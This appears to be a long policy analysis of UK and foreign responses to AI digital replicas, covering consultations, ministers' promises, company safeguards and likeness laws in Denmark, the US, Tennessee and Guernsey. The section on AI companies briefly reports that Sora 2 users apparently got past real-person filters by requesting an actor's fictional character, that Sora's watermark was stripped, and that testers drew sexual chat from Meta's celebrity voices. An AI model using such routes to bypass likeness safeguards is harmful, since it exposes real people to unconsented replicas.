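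Ministers had already used the department's phrase about innovation in a written statement of 18 March, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), when they promised to open a consultation that summer on the harms of unauthorised replicas. In responding to the signatories, DCMS restated this policy with a later date for the consultation, and neither accepted nor rejected a personality right.

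Protecting "legitimate innovation" need not conflict with what Equity wants. In its March report, the UK government gave examples of replicas it considers useful, such as dubbing that keeps an actor's own voice, synthetic voices for disabled people, and digital doubles that replace performers in risky stunts. A law based on consent would allow most of these, because the person copied would have agreed. Ministers have not said whether they would also protect companies whose tools let strangers make replicas without consent.

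### The opt-out plan

Government policy on replicas began as a minor part of a copyright consultation, which ran for ten weeks from 17 December 2024 and was mainly about AI training. Ministers could leave the law as it was, require a licence in every case, let AI companies mine copyright works freely, or let them do so unless the owner objected. They preferred the last option, with added transparency rules, and it became known as the opt-out plan.

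Actors would have gained little from an opt-out even if it had worked perfectly, because only the copyright owner could have objected.

The government received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the plan, though many sent or adapted template letters from campaigning organisations. The plan had little support from any group. People in the creative industries thought that opting out would be impractical and that a broad exception would reduce the value of their work. Some AI developers and researchers objected that the plan would be stricter than the rules in other countries, so it would not make Britain a competitive place to train models. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises DCMS, mentioned Elton John and Paul McCartney, two famous critics of the government's position, in *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer*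 (2026), an interview with the authors' collecting society ALCS.

The dispute spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament. The resulting Act required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI.

The UK Government's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024) raises digital replicas on page 30, in a section of about two pages that also covers other issues. According to Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, the government wanted views on whether to legislate for personality rights or amend performers' rights. The two numbered questions on replicas were vaguer. Officials asked whether the government's proposals on copyright and transparency would give people enough control over their image and voice in AI output, and what experience respondents had of replicas. Most of those who answered thought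 the proposals would not give them enough control, which is unsurprising because the proposals were about AI training.

In the consultation, officials did not explore criminal misuse in depth or ask about privacy or data protection law. These gaps are the best justification for a second consultation. Ministers had mostly gathered the creative industries' views on commercial copying, and they would need to know much more before giving the whole population a new right.

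Little happened on replicas for the next year. In April 2025, a parliamentarian asked how artists would keep control of their voice, style and likeness. Clark (2025), in *Arts*, replied for the government by referring to the consultation. In December, while Equity's members were voting on whether to refuse scans, Twycross (2025), in *Arts*, referred to it again and added that intervention "requires careful consideration" because the law was complex.

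### The report of March 2026

On 18 March 2026, the government published the report that the Act required. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then under Liz Kendall, made the statement to Parliament. But Nandy and Kendall wrote jointly to Dinenage's committee the same day (*Copyright and AI reports*, 2026), so Nandy had been involved in this policy for eight months before the actors' open letter reached her.

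Ministers announced that they no longer had a preferred option on AI training, but they did not rule any option out. Inquisitr and others therefore slightly overstate the change when they describe it as withdrawing the opt-out plan. At an earlier hearing, which UK Parliament transcribed, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked ministers to follow the Australian government and rule out a broad new copyright exception, but they did not. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* records that in May they added that they had no current plans to amend copyright law. A future minister could therefore revive the opt-out plan without breaking a promise, though the reaction to the first attempt would make this politically risky.

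Ministers waited mainly because they lacked evidence on whether weaker copyright would bring much AI investment to Britain, and how far the country would benefit if it did. They also wanted to please two industries. The creative industries contribute £146 billion to the economy and support 7% of jobs, by the government's figures, while the AI sector is the third largest in the world and growing much faster. In the same statement, ministers listed £500 million for new British AI businesses and £1 billion for public supercomputers, while creators got a consultation, a taskforce, a review and a working group.

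Ministers conceded much more on replicas than on training. They admitted the gaps in existing law and saw "a potential case" for giving everyone, famous or not, better control over how others replicate them. When officials met representatives of creators, rights holders, production companies and collecting societies, a personality right had more support than any other remedy. But the government committed only to considering whether such a right "may be appropriate".

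Some of this caution was reasonable. The British Copyright Council, which represents many parts of the creative industries, wanted ministers to work out how a new law would affect long-standing industrial relations procedures before recommending one. This matters for Equity, whose plan relies on collective agreements. If every actor held a separate right in her likeness, one cast member might be able to refuse terms the union had already negotiated for the whole cast, unless Parliament made clear whether the right or the agreement took precedence.

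The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) was "encouraged" by the report and said the government had committed to finding solutions. Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* found ministers and the Lords committee broadly aligned on replicas. They agreed about the problem, but the committee thought replicas were one of the few subjects on which Britain needed new legislation, as Ashfords notes, while ministers had not decided whether to legislate.

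Nearly all the firm promises that ministers made in March were promises to do more work.

| Subject | What ministers promised | What they left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas | A consultation, due in summer 2026 | Whether to create a personality right or any other new law |
| Labels on AI-generated content | A taskforce, with an interim report due in autumn 2026 | Whether to make labels compulsory |
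| Creators' control of their work online | A review of the available tools and of best practice on disclosing training data, with no date | Whether to force AI companies to disclose what they train on |
| Independent creators | A working group | Whether to help them license their work |
| AI training on copyright works | More evidence-gathering | Whether to change the law, and in whose favour |

The report contains one fairly definite proposal to change copyright law. British law has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988, and ministers proposed to remove that protection unless someone showed that it was worth keeping. This would make purely AI-generated material less valuable to own, but it would not help people who have been copied.

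### A new prime minister and new departments

In its formal response to the Lords committee on 15 May, the government repeated that the replica consultation would open in the summer, Wiggin reported. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave his first speech in the job on 20 July and within days moved to cut business rates for music venues. Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, welcomed the move and asked him to treat AI and copyright with the same urgency. Barbara Keeley is a Labour peer and chairs the Lords committee, so he faced pressure from his own party too. She warned that creators were losing control over the commercial use of their identities as well as their works.

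The government also reorganised its departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised the consultation in March, but by late August a Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade was answering the public's questions about AI training. By then, Nandy's department had added "Digital" to its name and had a minister for online safety.

Ministers do not seem to have explained why the consultation did not open in the summer as planned. The most likely reason is that a new prime minister arrived mid-summer and the department that had promised the consultation no longer existed in the same form. That is a reasonable excuse for a delay of a few months, but not a complete one, because officials had four months between the March statement and Burnham's arrival to write the questions, and they had already collected thousands of responses on the wider subject.

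In August, the government responded to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to find their own. The petition had passed 10,000 signatures by 12 August, which obliged the government to respond. Officials agreed that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights" and said they were studying what creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. They did not accept or reject a legal duty to disclose. Officials said any duty would have to be "workable and proportionate", and that they would decide after the review of creators' control that ministers had announced in March.

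The undecided question of disclosure matters more to the signatories' accusation of theft than anything DCMS has said about replicas. Disclosure is also one of the few points on which Equity and the producers broadly agree. In its response to the 2024 consultation, Pact opposed new legislation on replicas and wanted robust transparency about training instead.

The same answer mentioned that work on digital replicas was continuing. It gave no date for the consultation, although it was already 27 August.

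### Nandy's conference speech

Nandy made her clearest public promise in this area in her speech to the Labour Party conference on 30 September. The broadcaster and campaigner Georgia Harrison had told delegates that somebody had uploaded private videos of her without permission. Nandy pledged to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images" and, as quoted by Equity, to build a future in which abusive content is "not just removed, but removed forever".

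The quoted pledge would require websites to take material down and, if removal is to last "forever", to stop people from uploading it again. The law already requires some of this for intimate images. The pledge does not include a personality right, which would belong to the person in the picture.

The difference is largest for performers. Nobody would normally call an insurance advertisement in an actor's cloned voice abusive, so a promise to remove abusive content does not help the actor. A schoolteacher whose pupil has made a sexual deepfake of her might well gain more from Nandy's pledge than from a right to sue, since she may have neither the money nor the wish to take a teenager to court. Equity presented personality rights as the natural next step from the speech, but its case was weaker than it suggested, because ministers could keep Nandy's promise in full without creating such rights.

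### Dinenage's questions

In the ALCS interview, published in the autumn, a week before Nandy's speech, Dinenage said that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" and accused the government of inaction. Her criticism is fair on AI training, where ministers had abandoned their preferred approach without replacing it, but a little harsh on replicas. The government had been asking general questions about replicas in December 2024, and by March 2026 it had accepted that existing law leaves gaps.

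On 13 October she wrote to Ian Murray, the DCMS minister for creative industries, media and online safety. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) contains her six questions:

1. Where does ministerial responsibility for AI and copyright now sit?
2. What is the department doing to make sure that the government's AI strategy reflects copyright and creators' interests?
3. When will the replica consultation open?
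4. How far has the labelling taskforce got, and is its interim report still due in the autumn?
5. How is the government supporting collective licensing, in which one organisation sells AI companies permission on behalf of many creators?
6. When will the government publish its review of the tools that creators can use to control their work online?

The chair of the committee that scrutinises DCMS had to ask who was in charge, after DCMS had said only that it would work with other departments. The business department seems to be dealing with training, since it signed the August answer, and DCMS with replicas, since it responded to Equity's letter. This is inferred from only two public documents, and ministers may have divided the work differently.

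Handling training and replicas separately would make some sense, because they need different laws. But Equity's two-part plan divides the work differently. Officials who deal with intellectual property would have to write the half that covers performers, and officials who deal with online abuse would have to write the other half. The signatories addressed their letter to Nandy, who might need another minister's agreement to deliver the whole plan.

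Dinenage asked for answers by 30 October. It is unclear whether Murray met that deadline, but a month later DCMS partly answered her third question by promising, in a statement to the press, the consultation before the end of the year.

### How long a law might take

Even if the consultation opens in December, a personality right is probably years away. The previous consultation ran for ten weeks, and the government then took almost thirteen months to publish its report. At the same pace, ministers would announce their conclusions in spring 2028. They would still have to draft a bill and get it through Parliament before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029.

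Ministers could go faster this time, because replicas are a narrower subject and far fewer people may respond. The government also moved quickly on sexual deepfakes, bringing the offence of creating one into force in February 2026, about a month after the Grok episode. But Parliament had passed that offence the year before, so ministers only had to choose a starting date, whereas they do not yet have a draft of a personality right.

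## How have AI companies responded?

No AI company appears to have answered the letter publicly by 6 December 2026, and neither does techUK, the trade body for much of the British technology industry. Inquisitr, The A.V. Club and The News International covered the letter on 30 November without quoting a reply from a company. The silence doesn't reveal much, because the signatories wrote to a minister, named no company and made no direct request of the industry.

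The companies' earlier conduct is more informative. Several had already written rules about likeness, often after a famous actor complained.

### Scarlett Johansson and the "Sky" voice

In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT. She had played an AI assistant in the film *Her* (2013). Johansson declined and later said the idea "went against my core values", according to The A.V. Club. That month OpenAI released five voices for ChatGPT, including one called Sky.

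OpenAI's dispute with Scarlett Johansson began in May 2024, when the company demonstrated a more expressive version of Sky, a ChatGPT voice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" on social media. Johansson said the voice was so similar to hers that close friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI withdrew Sky after her lawyers contacted the company.

OpenAI said Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson. The Washington Post examined documents and recordings that supported this account. Sky was probably not a clone of Johansson's voice, though Altman's post encouraged people to associate the two. Johansson did not sue, so no court decided whether the resemblance was unlawful.

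The dispute shows why a personality right is hard to draft. If the right covered only copies made from a person's own recordings, a company could hire a soundalike and train a synthetic voice on her recordings instead. If it covered any close resemblance, Johansson might be able to stop another actress from licensing her own natural voice. A sensible test might be whether the company meant listeners to think of Johansson, in which case Altman's post would be good evidence against OpenAI.

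### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. To appear in other users' videos, living people had to record a short clip of themselves, which OpenAI used to check their identity and build a replica. They could then choose who could use the replica, and could delete any video that included it. Films and fictional characters had much weaker protection, because users could generate them unless the copyright owner objected.

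OpenAI's consent rule did not cover the dead. Users recreated the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the comedian Robin Williams, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). OpenAI stopped users from recreating Martin Luther King after his estate complained, and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask for the same.

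Hollywood's studios objected to the rule on characters. Their trade body said infringing videos had "proliferated" (MPR News, 2025). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. British creators had made much the same objection to the government's opt-out plan. Within days of the launch, Altman promised copyright owners controls closer to the opt-in system for people.

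The original rules should have protected Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, because he had never agreed to a replica. Users generated his face and voice anyway, and he alerted SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI did not explain in detail how this happened. A plausible explanation is that its filters checked for the names of real people, while users asked for the chemistry teacher Cranston played. A model trained on clips of the series would give that character Cranston's face. If so, the looser rule for characters let users get around the strict rule for real people.

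On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. The company expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and promised to deal quickly with complaints. The union and the agencies thanked the company for listening.

Cranston got a result in three weeks, far faster than he would have in court. But he was world-famous and had the backing of a union and a powerful agency. The statement gave nobody else an enforceable right, and it did not provide for anyone outside OpenAI to check whether the new safeguards worked.

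In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app, less than six months after launching it. It seems to have done so because of the cost of running the app rather than the dispute over likeness. The most detailed promises an AI company had made to actors therefore mostly concerned a product that no longer exists.

### How the companies' safeguards work

**Consent checks** are most common in voice cloning. ElevenLabs, a leading company, requires customers to read a prompt aloud to get its most accurate clones, and software compares the reading with the recordings they uploaded. This is a good way to stop a stranger from cloning someone's voice, because the stranger would have to speak the prompt in that voice on demand.

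For its quicker clones, ElevenLabs has relied on customers to confirm that they have the right to use the voice. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs', had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone without consent. An insurance company could have cloned an actor from her television work by falsely ticking a box. Someone who wanted to avoid that step could download an open model and run it on a home computer.

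**Blocks on real people** look for names in a user's request or known faces in the finished picture. Companies can change these rules whenever they choose. OpenAI's image generator used to refuse requests that named public figures, but in March 2025 the company began allowing pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. A block on names also doesn't protect a schoolteacher whose pupil uploads a photograph of her.

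**Likeness detection** looks for replicas that have already been published. YouTube opened its system to creators in October 2025, after testing it with clients of Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies. To use it, a person gives YouTube an identity document and a short video of her face. Software then searches new uploads for that face and shows her possible matches, which she can ask YouTube to remove.

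This is useful because nobody can watch everything on YouTube. But at launch the system detected only faces, so it would have missed the insurance advertisement, which copied a voice. It can also flag genuine clips of the person, and it searches only YouTube. She also has to give a large technology company a scan of her face to stop strangers from copying it, which some of the letter's signatories may find hard to accept.

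Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses facial recognition more narrowly, to block scam advertisements. When its systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the profile pictures of enrolled public figures, and block the advertisement if the face matches and the scam is confirmed. Meta extended this to Britain in 2025. It is useful against fake investment schemes that use celebrities' faces, but it won't help an actor whose replica advertises a legitimate product.

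Since 2024, anyone, famous or not, has been able to use a **takedown form** to ask YouTube to remove AI-generated material that looks or sounds like them. YouTube does not promise to agree, and considers whether viewers could identify the person, whether the video is realistic, and whether it is parody or has some public interest. These are reasonable questions, and a court applying a personality right would probably ask similar ones. But YouTube makes the decision under its own rules, and a person who disagrees cannot appeal to a judge or get damages through this process.

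**Watermarks** identify a picture or video as AI-generated. Some are visible, like the moving logo on Sora's videos, but third-party software could remove that logo within days of the launch. Others are invisible. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels that a matching detector can recognise, and it is designed to survive cropping and compression. A third method attaches a signed record of how a file was made, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include that record.

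Even a perfect watermark would only show viewers that a video was fake. That could greatly help a politician who has been falsely quoted, but it would do very little for a woman in a sexual deepfake, who objects to the video whether or not anyone believes it is real.

The safeguards also differ between companies, so performers have to repeat the same argument. In July 2026, nine months after the Sora statement, CAA complained about Muse, Meta's new image generator. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) quotes the agency's demand for "clear, documented consent" before any AI model uses a person's name, image, likeness or voice. CAA had helped to agree that principle with OpenAI, but the agreement did not bind Meta.

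### Why some companies want a likeness law

OpenAI, IBM and YouTube have all supported the NO FAKES bill, a proposal in the US Congress for a national right against unauthorised digital replicas. CAA has also supported it, and its chief executive, Bryan Lourd, argued for it in the New York Times less than two weeks before the British actors' names appeared. Inquisitr quotes Lourd as saying that everyone should have "the right to say no to an unwelcome use of our likeness".

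AI companies have business reasons to ask for a law that people could use against them. American companies already face likeness laws that vary from state to state, and one national rule would be cheaper to comply with than dozens of state ones. The bill would also protect platforms that remove a replica promptly after a complaint. YouTube already has a complaints system and detection software, so it would have to change less than a small competitor would. A clear right would also help companies that sell licensed replicas, since customers have less reason to pay for a voice if they can lawfully copy it.

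The companies' support may still be sincere, but given these commercial motives, they would probably resist a law that made them liable for every replica their users generated, whether or not anyone had complained.

AI companies also have less reason to want a new law in Britain than in the United States, as technology companies' answers to the UK government's consultation suggested. A national law in the United States could replace some of the rules they already face. Britain has no general likeness right to replace, so a personality right would mostly add to their obligations.

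A company can support a right against replicas and still oppose other claims that performers make about their voices. In August 2026, Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta were asking American judges to dismiss lawsuits by book narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The narrators allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems. Google can defend these cases and support the NO FAKES bill without contradiction, because the bill covers replicas and not training.

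### Actors who license their voices

Judi Dench licensed her voice to Meta. In September 2024 the company announced that users of its assistant, Meta AI, could choose the voice of Dench, Awkwafina, Kristen Bell, John Cena or Keegan-Michael Key. The voices were available first in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In November 2025, ElevenLabs announced that Michael Caine, who was 92 and had retired from acting, had licensed his voice to it. Businesses can ask to use the voice through a marketplace, where the rights holder can approve or refuse each project. Caine is not among the 25 people on the letter's published list of signatories.

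Dench is on that list, and licensing her voice to Meta is consistent with signing the letter. In the text on Megaphone UK, the signatories oppose "unauthorised and malicious" replicas, and Meta's replica of her voice was neither. An actor who sells the use of her voice has an extra reason to want protection, because free copies would reduce what she could charge.

Bell has done much the same in the United States. Earlier in 2026, she, Johansson and others signed an open letter denouncing AI theft and the unauthorised use of performers' likenesses, according to The A.V. Club.

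Dench's deal is slightly harder to reconcile with the letter's general accusation of theft against AI companies. Several groups of authors have sued Meta over AI training, and Dench had accepted Meta's money two years before she signed the letter. Still, a person can sell work to a company and object when that company uses other work without permission.

Meta's celebrity voices also show why consent has to include limits on use. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had assured the actors, including Dench, that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations, but the newspaper's testers got chatbots to hold such conversations in celebrity voices, including Cena's. Meta said the tests were contrived and did not reflect normal use, but it added restrictions. Actors with a contract are better protected than Stephen Fry was when somebody cloned his voice for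 a documentary, but they still depend on the company's software to enforce the limits it promised them.

Dench and Caine could also afford to refuse, but a narrator who needs an audiobook job often can't. A law that required only a signature would treat her agreement the same as theirs.

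## What do laws in other countries show?

Guernsey and Tennessee already have likeness laws, but these differ a good deal from what Equity wants. Bills in Denmark and the US Congress come closer, but neither had taken effect by 6 December 2026. None of the four yet shows whether a right like Equity's would reduce the number of deepfakes. The texts are still useful because they settle matters that the letter leaves open, such as whether anyone can sell the right.

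| | Denmark | US NO FAKES bill | Tennessee | Guernsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill introduced 8 October 2026 | Senate committee approved it 18 June 2026 | In force since 1 July 2024 | In force since 3 December 2012 |
| Who holds the right | Everyone, plus a separate right for performers | Everyone | Everyone | People and companies that register |
| What it covers | Face, voice, movements; performances | Voice and visual likeness | Name, photograph, voice, likeness | Name, face, voice, gestures, mannerisms |
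| After death | 50 years | Up to 70 years | 10 years, or longer if the heirs keep using it | Renewable without limit |
| Sale or licence | Transfer by agreement | Licences of up to 10 years | Both | Both |
| Exceptions | News; satire, unless it is dangerous misinformation | News and parody, among others | News, comment, criticism, satire | News and satire |
| Who is liable | Whoever shares the replica | Makers, distributors, and platforms that ignore a notice | Users, and suppliers of voice-copying tools | Whoever exploits the image commercially |
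| Main remedy | Removal and compensation | Removal and damages | Damages, court orders, a criminal charge | Damages and court orders |

### Denmark

Nine Danish political parties agreed in June 2025 to restrict the sharing of deepfakes. The culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* set a start date of 1 July 2026, which Denmark missed. A new culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). It is unclear whether parliament had passed it by 6 December.

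The ministry's draft would bar people from publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance, voice or movements without consent. A separate section would protect performers against imitations of their performances. B.T. reported that the October bill keeps this division between citizens and artists.

"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with the real person. The ministry says a replica with discreet elf ears might still mislead people, but one with neon green skin and pink eyes would not. It says a replica clearly labelled as digital usually would not mislead them either.

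This gap is serious for the schoolteacher whose pupil makes a sexual video of her, because a label would do little to reduce her distress. She would have to rely on the Danish criminal code, which punishes sharing manipulated sexual material with up to six months in prison. An insurance company that clones an actor's voice might also avoid liability by disclosing that the voice is artificial.

Without such a label, the actor would have a much stronger claim than in England. She would not need to be famous or prove malice, and the company would be liable even if it had published the clone through carelessness. But Danish law already protected her better than English law does. The ministry cites a 1965 Danish Supreme Court ruling about the actor Buster Larsen for the principle that commercial use of a person's image requires consent. English courts have never accepted such a general rule, so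 the same bill would change more in Britain than in Denmark.

The draft covers only publication, because the ministry reasons that publication does the harm. A man who makes a deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop would not infringe her right. The letter's signatories, however, want to prevent people from making malicious replicas at all.

Satire, parody and social criticism are exempt "unless the imitation constitutes misinformation" that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the October bill in similar terms. A fake video of a politician defecting would not be lawful just because someone posted it on a comedy page, since a court would consider how obvious the joke was and how much damage it could do. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard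 to draw. Someone once turned a selfie of hers into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she said she found it intrusive even if it was labelled satire.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that once the Danish law makes publishing a replica illegal, a person can report the replica as illegal content to get it removed. The platform then has to deal with the report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets the rules for how platforms handle illegal content. The new right carries no criminal penalty for the person who posted the replica, but that person could have to pay compensation, and a court could order copies removed or destroyed.

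The draft limits the performers' right to nationals or residents of the European Economic Area, so a British actor living in London would not qualify. She could still use the general right, which covers foreigners.

### The NO FAKES bill

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the current version of the NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) Act on 20 May 2026. It was the bill's fourth introduction in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), and none of the earlier versions passed.

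The bill covers a "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness (quoted in Cole and Borchard, 2026, *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*). This definition does not mention movement, so the bill would probably not protect a performance-capture actor whose face never appears. Every individual, famous or not, would hold the right. Anyone who produced or distributed an unauthorised replica could be liable (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*).

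In his November article supporting the bill, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, wrote that everybody should be able to refuse an unwelcome use of their likeness. The bill comes closer to that than most American likeness laws, which often protect only commercial value. But a schoolteacher could usually object only after someone had published the replica and she had found it. Lourd's agency would also benefit from the bill, because it takes a commission on its clients' earnings and an actor who can refuse a replica can charge more for agreeing to one.

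The bill would limit licences for replicas to ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The 2025 version also required a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses, and barred living people from selling the right outright. If those terms survive, an audiobook publisher could not permanently own a living narrator's voice. Her heirs could transfer the right for up to 70 years after her death. The 2025 version gave them ten years automatically, after which they had to show that they were still using her likeness in public.

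**Notice and takedown.** Suppose the insurance advertisement with the actor's cloned voice appears on an American video site. Some details below come from the 2025 version.

1. The actor, or someone acting for her, sends a notice to the person the site has appointed to receive complaints. She identifies herself and the video, and states that she did not authorise the replica.
2. The site now knows about the replica. This matters because its liability depends on knowing that the person shown did not agree, according to Piracy Monitor.
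3. The site takes the video down as soon as it practically can. The 2025 version set no deadline in hours.
4. Under the 2025 version, many sites also had to compare new uploads with a digital fingerprint of the video and remove further copies.
5. The site tells the uploader, who can dispute the removal. Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act* (2026) lists this counter-notice as a new feature. If it works as it does in American copyright law, the site can put the video back unless the actor goes to court.
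6. A site that has followed the procedure owes her no damages for having hosted the video. She can still sue the insurance company.

A site that ignores a valid notice could owe up to $750,000 for each work, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The 2025 version also penalised people who knowingly sent false notices. Americans already have a quicker route for sexual deepfakes, because the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

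The bill exempts news and parody. The office of Representative María Salazar, one of its sponsors, lists libraries, archives and research institutions among the exemptions added this year. The committee vote was unanimous, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) names three Republican senators who raised free speech concerns and a Democrat who commented on the duties placed on platforms. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, oppose the bill.

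LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's approval of a substitute text in June as the latest step. That text may have changed some of the details above. The full Senate and the House must both pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time.

### Tennessee

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act amended a 1984 Tennessee law on the use of people's names and images. Its main change was to add the voice, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes the act as including "a simulation of the voice". The act never mentions artificial intelligence, so it would also cover simulations made by other methods.

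The Act was passed mainly for recording artists, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes it as letting them sue over commercial use of their voices. But the right belongs to every individual. It is property that people can license or sell, and when they die it passes to their heirs, who keep it for ten years and then for as long as they continue to use it commercially. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue on an artist's behalf. This helps a singer who cannot afford a lawyer, but only if she and the company want the same thing.

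In 1988 a federal appeals court in California let Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her, and she later won $400,000. Fowler and Fowler (2025), in a law review article on the Act, therefore overgeneralise when they write that under existing American law anyone could release new work imitating a famous singer's voice without legal consequences. Suing over a song is harder than suing over an advertisement because free speech protects songs more strongly. Tennessee's law covers more than advertising, since it also applies to people who knowingly make an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public.

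The Act's most unusual provision lets a victim sue anyone who supplies a software tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to make unauthorised recordings of a person's voice. An app that advertises clones of named singers would probably qualify, but a general voice generator probably would not, because most customers have lawful uses for it. Only a court can settle what "primary purpose" means. Proskauer, another law firm, notes that litigants could read it in several ways. For example, it could mean the use that the developer advertises, or it could cover only tools with no lawful use.

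No court appears to have done so, and there seem to be no reported judgments on AI voices under the Act almost two and a half years after it took effect. Patterson Intellectual Property Law's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* (2025) considers the Act's first year a success because other states and Congress were using it as a guide. That is evidence of influence on legislators, but little evidence of whether anyone in Nashville has stopped a clone. Some singers may have done so with a lawyer's letter, which would leave no public record. The threat is credible on paper because the Act provides for damages and, according to Entertainment Partners, a payroll company for film productions, makes unauthorised commercial use of an identifiable voice a misdemeanour.

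The evidence from other American states is somewhat better. In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of a podcast that had released an hour of comedy in an imitation of his voice. The case settled within about three months, and the podcasters agreed to remove the recording permanently. In 2025 a New York judge allowed two voice actors to continue with claims against the AI company Lovo under the state's existing likeness law, but dismissed their trade mark claims. Neither case needed a new law on AI, but both had an identifiable defendant, which the victim of an anonymous deepfake lacks.

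### Guernsey

Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, opened its image rights register on 3 December 2012, five days after its parliament approved the legislation, according to Guernsey Registry's *Image Rights Register opens for business* (2012). The register predates convincing AI replicas by years, and its purpose was mainly commercial.

Guernsey calls the person or company on its register a "personnage". Registration creates an image right, a form of property that the holder can license or sell. The right can cover a voice, a silhouette, a gesture or a mannerism, according to the legal site Mondaq. Of the four lists, Guernsey's is the closest to the letter's. Somebody can also register a person who died up to a century ago. The right lasts three years, and the holder can renew it indefinitely.

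Very few people have registered image rights in Guernsey. Alliott Global's *Registering image rights in Guernsey* (2017) gives 64 registrations by March 2017, or about fifteen a year. More recent totals do not seem to be public. The figure comes from a firm that promotes the register and calls registrations "steady", so it is unlikely to be an underestimate.

Take-up is low for good reasons. Applicants must use a registered agent, and the right applies only in Guernsey, where few advertisers or deepfake makers are likely to be. The first person on the register was a personal branding expert, who could use it to stop others from taking "unfair commercial advantage of her image", according to *Guernsey's image rights register* by her lawyers, Carey Olsen. The register would not have helped the schoolteacher, because she would have had to register before her pupil made the video, and he wasn't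 trying to make money.

The register suggests that a right that depends on paperwork will mostly attract people with a commercial interest, but it doesn't show how well an image right works against AI.

### Which is closest to Equity's plan?

Denmark's bill is the closest to Equity's proposal, because both give performers one right and everyone another. The main difference is that Equity wants a property right in the performer's likeness, while the Danish draft protects performers against imitations of their performances. A fake holiday photo of an actor may not imitate a performance, in which case she would have only the general right. Denmark's general right doesn't specifically cover false attribution, although a realistic fake interview would usually break the rule on consent.

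The Danish draft would suit Equity's approach to bargaining quite well. Denmark has a system of extended collective licences, under which an agreement with a representative organisation can also cover performers who are not members. The draft applies that system to the performers' right but not to the general right, on the ground that personal characteristics are too closely tied to someone's personality.

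On licensing, the NO FAKES bill is a better model for Equity than the Danish draft because it sets a ten-year limit. The Danish draft lets people transfer consent and later use by agreement, with no similar limit.

Britain could not simply adopt the Danish removal system either. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, content can count as illegal because it breaks a civil law, but the duties that Ofcom enforces under Britain's Online Safety Act mostly concern criminal content. The Danish right is not a criminal law. If Parliament copied it word for word, a platform that ignored the actor's complaint about the insurance advertisement might lose its usual defence as a host, and she could then sue. But Ofcom would have no obvious power to make the platform act, and the 48-hour rule would still apply only to intimate images.

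## Would a personality right stop malicious deepfakes, and at what cost?

In the text on Megaphone UK, the signatories ask for rights they can use to "prevent malicious digital replicas being made of us". Paul W Fleming, who leads their union, made a more modest claim in September, when he said in Equity's response to Nandy's speech that personality rights would "significantly strengthen" people's ability to fight deepfakes. His claim is more realistic, because a right to sue mostly helps after the damage has started and works best against a defendant with a known address and money to lose.

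### The three cases again

Equity's plan would most help the actor whose voice an insurance company cloned for a radio advertisement. She would no longer have to be famous, or show that listeners thought she had endorsed the policy. She would only have to prove that the voice was a replica of hers and that she had not licensed it. Most insurers would probably settle at that point, because a judge could stop the campaign and make them pay the fee she would have charged.

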